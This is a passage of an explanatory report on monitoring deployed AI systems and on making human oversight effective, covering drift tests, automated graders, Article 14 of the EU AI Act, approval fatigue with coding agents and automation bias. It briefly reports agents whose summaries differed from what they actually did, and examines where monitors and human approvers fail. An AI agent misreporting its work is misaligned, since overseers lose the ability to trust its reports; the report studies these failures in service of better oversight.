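*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested the effect of such delays on a monitor for a mental-health model. The monitor triggered an alert when precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are right, fell by more than 5%. With no delay, the alert came soon after the model began to deteriorate, and with a one-week delay it came several steps later. With a one-month delay it never came, largely because the delay took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps. A longer simulation might have produced an alert, but only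 after the model had been deteriorating for over a month.

A deployer that can't wait for answers can measure whether the inputs have changed. Software first converts each scan into a vector **x**, a list of numbers describing its features. It can then calculate how far the scan lies from the average **μ** of a set of reference scans. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

*D*(**x**) = √((**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**))

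Here **S** is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If scans almost always have the same brightness, a small difference in brightness adds a lot to the distance. With only one feature, *D* is the number of standard deviations from the average.

To compare two whole batches of scans, analysts often use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. A function φ turns each scan's features into a longer list that also reflects their spread and combinations. The software averages the lists in each batch and takes the squared distance between the averages:

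MMD² = ‖mean φ(old) − mean φ(new)‖²

It then shuffles the scans between the two batches many times to see how large a distance chance alone would produce. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the distances from the shuffles, the inputs have probably drifted.

Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and two universities, combined distances with control charts in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*. They simulated a hospital that processes 100 CT images a day. Up to 1% of the images showed the body from the wrong angle in the first month, and 3–5% did in the second. A cumulative test triggered an alert two days after the change. A three-standard-deviation chart triggered one on day 37 but then returned to normal, so staff could easily have dismissed the alert as a fluke.

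The choice of features mattered more than the choice of chart. The software recognised only 1.4% of the wrongly angled images when it had learned its features without labelled examples, but 98% when it had learned them from labelled examples. A deployer can't always get such examples, because it may not know in advance what the unusual inputs will look like.

### Drift without loss of accuracy

Input drift and loss of accuracy can occur separately. Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. When COVID-19 arrived, a previously uncommon pattern of cloudy lungs became frequent, and many patients with other illnesses stayed away. A drift test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the change after a delay. The model's average AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, barely changed.

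The model may still have become less safe for some patients. The average covered 14 findings, so it could have hidden a decline in one of them. Software also extracted the "correct" answers from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues note that drift can distort such automatic labels.

The drift test also needed a lot of data. In a separate experiment, the researchers added men to the new batch to see when the test would detect the change. With 500 images per batch, it never did, even when the added men made up half the batch. With 4,000 images, it detected the change once the added men made up 40%. A small hospital could take months to collect that many X-rays.

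Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separated drift from accuracy more cleanly by making changes that could not affect a model's answers. The last step of their two chest X-ray models multiplies a vector of internal features **h** by a matrix **W** and adds a constant **b**. If **Wδ** = 0, then

**W**(**h** + **δ**) + **b** = **Wh** + **b**,

and adding **δ** changes the features without changing the output. The researchers made six such changes. A monitor of the internal features triggered an alert for all six and a monitor of the outputs for none. In these cases, the feature monitor was right that something had changed, but a hospital that switched off the model in response would have gained nothing.

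They also altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. The feature monitor triggered an alert in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The shift in the model's average output probabilities best predicted how much a standard error score would worsen, while a signal based on internal features best predicted the loss of AUROC. Both models had performed poorly on this set of X-rays even before the alterations, so the percentages may differ for a model that a hospital would use. The algebra, however, applies to any model with the same kind of final step.

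A drift score can also be useful without being a reliable sign of harm. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes its score as a "sensitive but not specific indicator" of changes in performance. Missing a real problem is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. If the right answer changes while the input looks the same, as with the trucks that began to carry weapons, the input and output monitors can both fail to raise an alert. Operators therefore have good reason to collect a new batch of checked answers after an input alert, and to keep checking answers even when there are no alerts.

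Some newer methods try to track accuracy more closely without knowing the correct answers. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* uses patients' age, sex and similar details to predict how often an AI tool should report each finding, then applies a cumulative test to the difference between the predicted and actual rates. This corrects for changes in the mix of patients, but a real outbreak could be mistaken for a tool that had begun to report too many findings. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models to find harmful changes while ignoring harmless ones. Its statistical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rate varied noticeably from run to run.

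### Automated graders

Language models can write far more than people have time to check. One company's system drafts notes for more than a million medical appointments a week, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues. Developers and deployers increasingly use automated graders, which are AI models that score another system's output against written criteria. Some monitors also check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but that reasoning is becoming less dependable for this purpose.

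A grader can agree with clinicians most of the time and still fail to catch unsafe outputs. If clinicians judge five of 100 notes unsafe, a grader that passes every note agrees with them on 95 but misses all five unsafe ones. Deployers therefore need to know what share of real errors the grader catches (its sensitivity) and how often it flags good outputs. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of advice on children's health in which graders passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In another study, graders were good at spotting added or altered facts in clinical notes, but little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed.

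If clinicians have checked some of the same outputs, analysts can correct the grader's total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out this approach. Put in terms of errors, the corrected rate is

true error rate = (*f* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*),

where *f* is the share of all outputs that the grader flags, *a* is the share of real errors it flags and *b* is the share of good outputs it flags. Suppose the grader flags 80% of real errors and 5% of good outputs. If it flags 8% of all outputs, the true error rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. The raw score was double the true rate.

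The correction becomes unreliable when the grader barely distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, and a large volume of graded text can't make up for this. If the grader flags 30% of errors and 20% of good outputs, the divisor is only 0.10, so a chance fluctuation of one percentage point in *f* moves the estimate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates become unstable in this way.

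Monitoring results can also shift because the grader changed. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, rewording the instruction to the grader raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A deployer that changed the instruction halfway through the year might wrongly conclude that its note-writing system had become much worse.

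*Who Drifted* (2026) uses anchor cases, a fixed set of outputs that people have already labelled, to tell whether the grader or the system has drifted. If the grader's verdicts on the anchors change, the grader has drifted. If they stay the same while its scores for new outputs change, the system is more likely to have drifted. In experiments on two datasets, the method kept its rate of wrongly attributing drift to the grader within the chosen limit. It assumes that the human labels remain valid, so people have to renew the anchors when the standard for a good answer changes. Abou Mrad and colleagues would add regular clinician review of new cases, since an old set can't show how well the grader handles current ones. They propose a cumulative test of how often clinicians and the grader disagree, though nobody has yet established how well this would work in practice.

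### What "continuous" should mean

A participant at the CAISI workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" NIST (2011) had already given a sensible answer for information security, where "continuous" means often enough to support risk-based decisions. The formula for extra errors can turn this into a time limit. If the hospital will accept at most 100 extra errors from a rise to 6%, at 20 a day it has five days to detect and fix the problem. A weekly review can't meet that limit, however good the reviewers are.

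Different measurements can be taken at different intervals. At the Mayo Clinic, software emails technical staff about failures and high memory use as part of daily monitoring. The team examines usage and drift every week, and collects users' opinions for a yearly review. These intervals make sense because a failure to run is easy to detect and needs quick attention, while what doctors find useful changes more slowly and takes longer to measure.

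Looking at results more often doesn't by itself produce more information. If the hospital divides its 200 weekly checks into daily batches of about 29, the three-standard-deviation limit rises to about 15%, because small batches vary more. Staff would also have seven chances a week to get a false alarm. A cumulative test makes better use of small batches, but the checks still cost money. Participants at the CAISI workshops named cost as a reason organisations may avoid monitoring, especially when a person has to be involved or an AI agent's tasks are long.

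### From alert to repair

An alert shows that a measurement has changed but not why. At Mayo, radiologists' recorded use of a body-composition tool suddenly rose far above its normal range. The cause was a new user who wanted a different tool's results and was clicking on the wrong ones. The team explained how to use the display and improved the training materials, and the model needed no repair.

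Similar alerts can also call for different interventions. When a changed text label stopped scans from reaching Mayo's nerve-fibre tool, support staff ran it by hand until the team corrected the routing. Weekly runs of a prostate tool also fell to zero because of a change in the technical architecture. The department already had another model that did the job, so the team retired the old one. An organisation can decide in advance who will investigate and who has the authority to stop the system, but it usually can't choose the remedy until it knows the cause.

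The mildest intervention is to correct individual outputs. A deployer can also limit the system, as Mayo did by excluding very large images, or roll it back to an earlier version. Rolling back helps with faults caused by an update, but not with those caused by a change in the patients. It also requires staff to have kept a working copy, which is especially important behind an air gap. For serious faults, the deployer may have to pause the system, and the law may require someone to report the incident.

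Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend setting the criteria for a rollback before release. Poor clinical performance should then trigger a rollback even if the automated grader's scores have risen. Without such criteria, people under pressure to keep a useful system running can easily find reasons to wait for more data.

Pausing a system can also cause harm. When Mayo's artery-outlining tool produced no result, specialists did the work from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. The tool usually runs about 159 times a week, so pausing it completely would add roughly 66 hours of turnaround time each week. For the bleed detector, the hospital should compare the errors at 6% with those radiologists would make without it. If radiologists would miss more bleeds on their own, it may be safer to keep the detector running and add a second reader until it is repaired.

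The fallback therefore needs testing before the system goes into use. A hospital should know how many scans its staff can read by hand in a day, and which patients would have to wait. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that an automated grader that blocks unsafe outputs or directs urgent cases to a doctor also needs a fallback tested in advance, because switching the grader off removes a safeguard.

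After a repair, the hospital can make its cumulative test more sensitive by starting the running total at half the threshold (7 in the bleed example) instead of zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that this reduces the average number of measurements before an alert from 10.4 to 6.4 when the shift is one standard deviation, while false alarms rise only slightly, from one in 465 measurements to one in 430. If the repair involved a new model, the hospital also needs a new baseline, because the 4% baseline described the old model.

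Whoever checks the repair should use a different measure from the one that guided it. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study of a prompt meant to make medical AI less overconfident. The prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one automated grader, but by only 13.1 points when scored by a grader from another model family. It also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model, but a team that looked only at the first grader's score would have recorded a successful repair.

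## What makes human oversight effective

Gaube and colleagues consider human oversight effective if it makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. By that standard, a hospital can appoint an overseer, write a procedure and buy a dashboard and still not have effective oversight, because alerts don't protect anyone unless someone acts on them.

### In the loop, on the loop and afterwards

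A person is in the loop if the system must wait for their approval before each action, as when a radiologist must sign every AI-drafted report before the surgeon sees it. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while they watch and can interrupt. When the person does nothing, an on-the-loop system carries on instead of waiting. If a system acts unless someone objects within 60 seconds, that person is therefore on the loop, even if the screen has a button marked "Approve".

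In later review, people check samples and trends after the outputs have taken effect. This is too late for the first patient, but it can reveal faults that no single case would show.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) adds "human-in-command", in which people keep final authority over the system's objectives. The term is most useful for describing decisions about whether to use a system and for what purpose.

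These labels describe when a person can act, but not who does what. Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer, which contains the work, the AI system and the people using it, from an oversight layer, which contains the people, tools and rules for watching that work. Real-time oversight includes approving and interrupting, systemic oversight includes reviewing trends, and compliance oversight includes checking legal and contractual duties. An overseer who can't remove a risk refers it to someone else. For example, a radiologist can correct one report but has to ask the developer to retrain the model. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system with two overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

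The framework also sets three increasingly demanding standards of success. The lowest is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. This often depends on the system detecting that limit, which most systems can't do accurately, according to *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild of a European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) report. The next standard is error detection, in which a person notices a bad output and decides whether to override it. The highest is synergy, in which the person overrules the system when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, so the two together do better than either alone.

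An overseer can be good at detecting errors and still make things worse. Suppose the bleed detector gets 40 of 1,000 scans wrong and the overseer corrects 24 of them, but also overrules 30 of the 960 correct answers. The final count is 46 errors, six more than without the overseer. Overriding reduces the number of errors only if

*a* × *p* > *b* × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the system's error rate, *a* is the share of its errors that the overseer corrects and *b* is the share of its correct answers that the overseer spoils. With *p* at 4% and *a* at 60%, *b* has to stay below 2.5%. If the detector improves and *p* falls to 1%, *b* has to stay below about 0.6%. A hospital may reasonably accept a higher *b* if the spoiled answers are mostly false alarms and the corrected ones are missed bleeds.

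### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has all of the following:

- Causal power: an available action that makes a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: enough knowledge of the system, the risk, the possible interventions and their likely results.
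- Self-control: the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive.
- Fitting intentions: the will to reduce risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

Epistemic access includes knowing how the system works and knowing the facts of the case. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as an obstacle rather than a separate condition. It limits what the overseer can find out and, in extreme cases, removes the chance to act.

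They also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. So an overseer who lacked the power or the information to prevent an accident is not morally responsible for it, even if their job description says otherwise. Organisations may still blame that person, and Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers could become scapegoats. Overseers seem to notice when they have no real power over the outcome. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one.

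"If and only if" is too strong, because meeting the conditions does not guarantee effective oversight. An alert, well-informed and well-meaning radiologist can still misjudge an ambiguous scan. Sterz and colleagues could reply that this radiologist's knowledge was not "sufficient", but that would make it impossible to tell in advance whether an overseer meets the condition. The list is more useful for working out why oversight fails than for certifying that it will succeed.

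Motive is probably the easiest condition to overlook, because an organisation can undermine it without meaning to. If overseers must file a report each time they override the system, they may let doubtful outputs pass. A manager who must fill a post with the strongest candidate on paper and also correct unfairness in the AI's ranking has a conflict of interest. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance also discourage overseers from intervening. *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (Fox Rothschild, 2025) lists the authority to act "without fear of repercussions" among the EDPS's conditions.

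### The abilities listed in Article 14

Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that overseers can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table lists these alongside the conditions that Sterz and colleagues match to them.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Condition |
|---|---|
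| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation | Epistemic access |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on its output | Epistemic access, self-control |
| (c) Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access |
| (d) Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control |
| (e) Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Causal power, self-control |

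The Act has little that corresponds directly to fitting intentions, though its penalties give organisations a reason to comply. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list covers the system's output but not its input. A radiologist may understand what "no bleed" means without knowing that the scanner cut off part of the skull. The list doesn't mention time either, but Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, and a court might read "support" as including enough time.

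In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) stresses that Article 14 requires someone who can override the system, and that merely having a person present is not enough. On the related question of classification, the European Commission's draft guidelines say that adding a person who can't overturn a system's output does not take the system out of the high-risk class. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that regulators can see whether a deployer appointed and trained someone but can hardly tell whether that person would catch an error. For remote biometric identification, the Act also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

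### Twenty seconds, a dangerous stop button and a summary

A benefits office might give reviewers 20 seconds to accept or reject each AI recommendation to stop someone's payments. The reviewers have causal power, because clicking "Reject" keeps the payments going. They may also be alert and well-meaning. But nobody can read a file of medical letters in 20 seconds, so they lack epistemic access and can't properly check the recommendation. Twenty seconds would be enough, though, to confirm that a letter has the right name on it. The office can find out how long a proper check takes by timing careful reviewers on files with known errors.

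Even a working stop button may not let an overseer prevent harm, because stopping the system can itself cause harm. If a nurse switches off an automated insulin system that is giving strange doses, the patient may be left without insulin. Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, from options that work but are unattractive. The nurse's button works, but it prevents harm only if a colleague can then give insulin by hand. Otherwise, the nurse can only choose the lesser harm. The "safe state" in Article 14 is therefore the most important part of the rule on stopping. The designer might meet this requirement by having the system fall back to a dose that a doctor set in advance.

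An overseer who sees only the AI's own summary can't independently check its work, even with full authority and plenty of time. If the summary reads "40 records updated, no problems found", the only evidence comes from the system being checked. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in mid-2025 and found that some treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then did. The interviews also revealed gaps between what agents reported and what they did. A summary can help an overseer decide where to look, but someone also has to compare a random selection of summaries with logs that the agent can't edit.

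### How people supervise agents

If an agent takes 300 steps an hour, an overseer who approves each one has at most 12 seconds per step. Software developers already face a version of this problem, because coding agents can ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

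Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run commands. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time overall, but their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

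The testers stopped only six commands that the automated check let through. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, an increase of about half a percentage point.

Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative, and the testers had less reason to be careful than developers whose own databases were at risk. The announcement also gives no rate of safe commands wrongly blocked in the test. Even so, the result is strong evidence against relying on a person to approve a long stream of mostly harmless actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is consistent with the study if such changes are rare enough for the reviewer to give each one careful attention.

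Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still approve agent actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving any trace in the code. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

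Two of the survey's findings bear on Article 14. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear of more incidents. The 65 developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of seven types of action. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Still, the findings give little support to the idea that making overseers aware of a risk will make them careful.

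People often move from approving each action (in-the-loop supervision) to monitoring the system and intervening when needed (on-the-loop supervision). Anthropic figures quoted by CFA UK, an investment professionals' body, show that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, so they are still supervising it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code's longest unsupervised runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

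Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers put most of their oversight effort in before and after an agent's run and rarely watched it work. They restricted what the agent could touch, agreed a plan with it, split the task into small pieces and reviewed the result. This is a sensible use of limited attention if the agent's actions are reversible. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with hundreds of small ones. An overseer of a hospital agent might therefore approve its plan and any irreversible step, such as sending a prescription, while software checks the rest and records every step.

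### Choosing what to review

Suppose an office's AI system produces 5,000 outputs a day, and five reviewers each have six hours for checking them. At three minutes per case, they can check

5 × 6 × 60 / 3 = 600 cases,

or 12% of the total. Checking everything would take 250 hours a day, or 42 reviewers. If a manager insists that the five check everything anyway, each case gets 21.6 seconds, and the office is back to the 20-second review.

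The office therefore has to choose which 600 outputs to check. If 4% of the 5,000 daily outputs are wrong, there are 200 errors a day, and a random 600 will contain about 24 of them. If software can pick out 500 risky outputs that contain half the errors, the reviewers could check all 500, along with 100 chosen at random from the other 4,500. If they recognised every error they saw, they would find about 102, more than four times as many as in a random 600.

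The 100 random checks would account for only about two of those errors, but they are the office's only way to find errors the software doesn't flag. After 30 days, the office would have 3,000 random checks, enough to estimate the error rate among unflagged outputs to within about half a percentage point. Severity should also affect which outputs the office reviews. A 1% chance of wrongly stopping someone's income is more worth reviewing than a 20% chance of a misspelt street name.

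Sterz and colleagues describe another way to choose which cases go to a person, called conformal prediction. The system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead with it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people choose more accurately from such a set than from all the possible answers. However, the guarantee holds only on average over many cases, and drift can make it fail.

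Even with the better selection, about 98 errors a day get through. The office can add reviewers, improve the system or use it for fewer decisions, but it can't truthfully tell the public that a person checks every case.

### Matching oversight to risk

Most proposals divide scarce human attention according to risk. The EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and fail-safe oversight for high-risk processing and allows lighter approaches elsewhere. Kandikatla and Radeljić assign a form of oversight to each level of risk. For example, a researcher should confirm an AI's choice of patients for a clinical trial, while an AI that processes reports of non-serious side effects can work alone and pass difficult cases to a person.

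The side-effects example shows a weakness in the method. If the AI wrongly classifies a serious reaction as non-serious, the case gets lighter oversight, so a human is less likely to catch the error. Randomly checking the cases the AI handles alone would reduce this risk.

A deployer choosing a form of oversight has to consider both how much harm an error could do and at which point a person could realistically prevent it. For a high-risk system, an approval step may seem strictest, yet if the approver has 12 seconds per action, it may protect people less than a tested automatic block and a careful review each evening.

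How much autonomy an agent gets may depend more on who is in charge of it than on the task. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. An organisation that wants riskier work to get closer oversight will probably have to set the rules centrally.

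### Tasks that outrun their overseers

Some critics doubt that people can oversee AI effectively. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, as arguing in 2022 that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions" and that oversight policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty government algorithms. Green would shift the burden to institutions. Under his proposal, as summarised in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an agency would have to justify and evaluate a system, and a democratic body would have to review and approve it.

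Nobody can weigh each action of a program that makes thousands of decisions a second, and watching several interacting agents in real time may be just as unrealistic. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the irony that organisations often adopt AI because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Staff who rarely do the task may also gradually lose the skill they need to judge the AI's work.

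A human overseer can be effective without being better than the system overall, if they can correct some of its errors without overturning too many of its right answers. A person with different information can sometimes do this. For example, a nurse who reads scans far worse than an AI detector may know that it has matched a scan to the wrong patient.

People can also partly address the problem of speed by making their decisions before and after the system acts. For example, they can set a spending limit before a fast trading program starts, let software halt it at that limit, and review the day's trades afterwards. This works if the losses are limited and repairable. It does not help if a single fast action can kill, because the safeguard is then the automatic limit, and the human role is to decide where to set it.

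For complex tasks, people can sometimes check the result without following the process. An engineer may not understand how an agent designed a bridge but can still test the design against known loads. This works less well for tasks such as writing a long intelligence assessment, where checking the conclusion may take as long as writing the assessment.

Green's proposal also addresses part of the problem, since an institution can refuse a system that nobody could supervise. But approval before use, like testing before use, can't account for later changes, so it works better as an addition to oversight during use than as a replacement. Green also wants evidence that people can oversee a system before the law relies on them to oversee it. Deployers can collect some of this evidence by planting known errors among real cases, as Anthropic did with its testers. If overseers still miss most of the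 planted errors after getting more time and better information, the deployer should stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

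## How well people catch AI errors

Overseers spend most of their time watching a system that works, which prepares them poorly for its failures. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the rest, including rare emergencies. But people who no longer run the process by hand lose the practice they need to take over. A skilled operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new level, but one who is out of practice may make it swing above and below the target, and then struggle to tell whether the fault or their own corrections caused the swings.

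Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least experience of things going wrong.

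The argument applies best to overseers who only watch or approve. A radiologist who reads every scan alongside an AI tool still practises each day, although the tool can influence what the radiologist notices.

### Five ways to miss an error

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice (errors of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert (errors of omission). The table compares automation bias with four related failures.

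| Failure | What happens | How it would show in data |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | People follow a machine against other evidence | With wrong advice, they fail on cases they get right unaided |
| Complacency | People check a trusted system less | They open fewer source files the longer the system seems reliable |
| Loss of vigilance | Attention fades during a long, uneventful watch | They catch fewer errors as the watch goes on, and more again after a break |
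| Alarm fatigue | False alerts teach people to ignore alerts | They respond to real alerts more slowly or less often as false ones increase |
| Loss of skill | Ability declines for lack of practice | They do worse without the AI than before they started using it |

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. On its own, this count can overstate automation bias because it includes trainees who would have made the same mistake unaided.

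In Anthropic's study of coding agents, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Complacency, loss of vigilance or alarm fatigue could explain the decline. If refusals recovered after a rest, loss of vigilance would be the most likely cause, and shorter sessions would help. Testers who had learned to click through harmless requests would probably return to that habit after a rest.

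*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, reports that about 88% of a widely used sepsis warning model's alerts were false, or seven false alerts for every true one. That makes alarm fatigue likely, since a doctor who ignored every alert would have been right about most of them. The evaluation behind this figure measured the model and not the doctors' responses, so it can't show how many of them stopped paying attention.

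### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

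The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but they did not test this.

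Most of the experiments predate current language models, and as AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews. Average accuracy is also an imperfect measure of oversight, because it usually counts a trivial error and a fatal one equally. An overseer who prevents a few deaths but makes many small mistakes may be worth having.

As the earlier bleed-detector example showed, an overseer who catches most errors can still add more than they remove. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and an overseer corrects 60% of the errors but wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs. The number of errors left is

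50 × 0.40 + 950 × 0.02 = 20 + 19 = 39

At 4% wrong overrides, the total is

50 × 0.40 + 950 × 0.04 = 20 + 38 = 58,

which is more than the 50 errors there would have been with no overseer. An organisation that counts only the errors its overseers catch can't tell the helpful overseer from the harmful one, because both catch 30.

### When the advice is wrong

Wrong advice can mislead even specialists. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group put in the correct category:

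| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap may be due to correct suggestions helping, so the table may overstate the harm done by the wrong ones. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that experienced specialists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often it misleads them at work.

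A missing alert can be just as harmful. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Because the same readers also worked unaided, this is more direct evidence of harm than the mammography experiment. But the sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

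Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a brain aneurysm study with nine readers and 20 cases. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% normal without the AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% normal with or without it. With so few readers, one unusually stubborn or trusting reader could have changed the result considerably.

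Wrong advice from people can mislead too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more reliable system may therefore make fewer errors, but each one may be harder for its overseer to catch.

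### Experiments with language models

Language models make errors harder to catch because they can give a wrong answer in fluent, confident prose. In one randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI worked through six written cases with optional advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others, according to Sánchez.

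*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the common plan of sending people only the cases where the AI is least sure. The model got 76 of 122 such questions wrong. When participants could see its two most likely answers, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. People can therefore doubt a wrong answer and still fail to correct it, and the 60% in the worked example would be a demanding target on questions this hard.

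People can also fail to use good advice. In an earlier trial, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not establish which.

### Telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones

Security work often combines time pressure with poor information. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to judge whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

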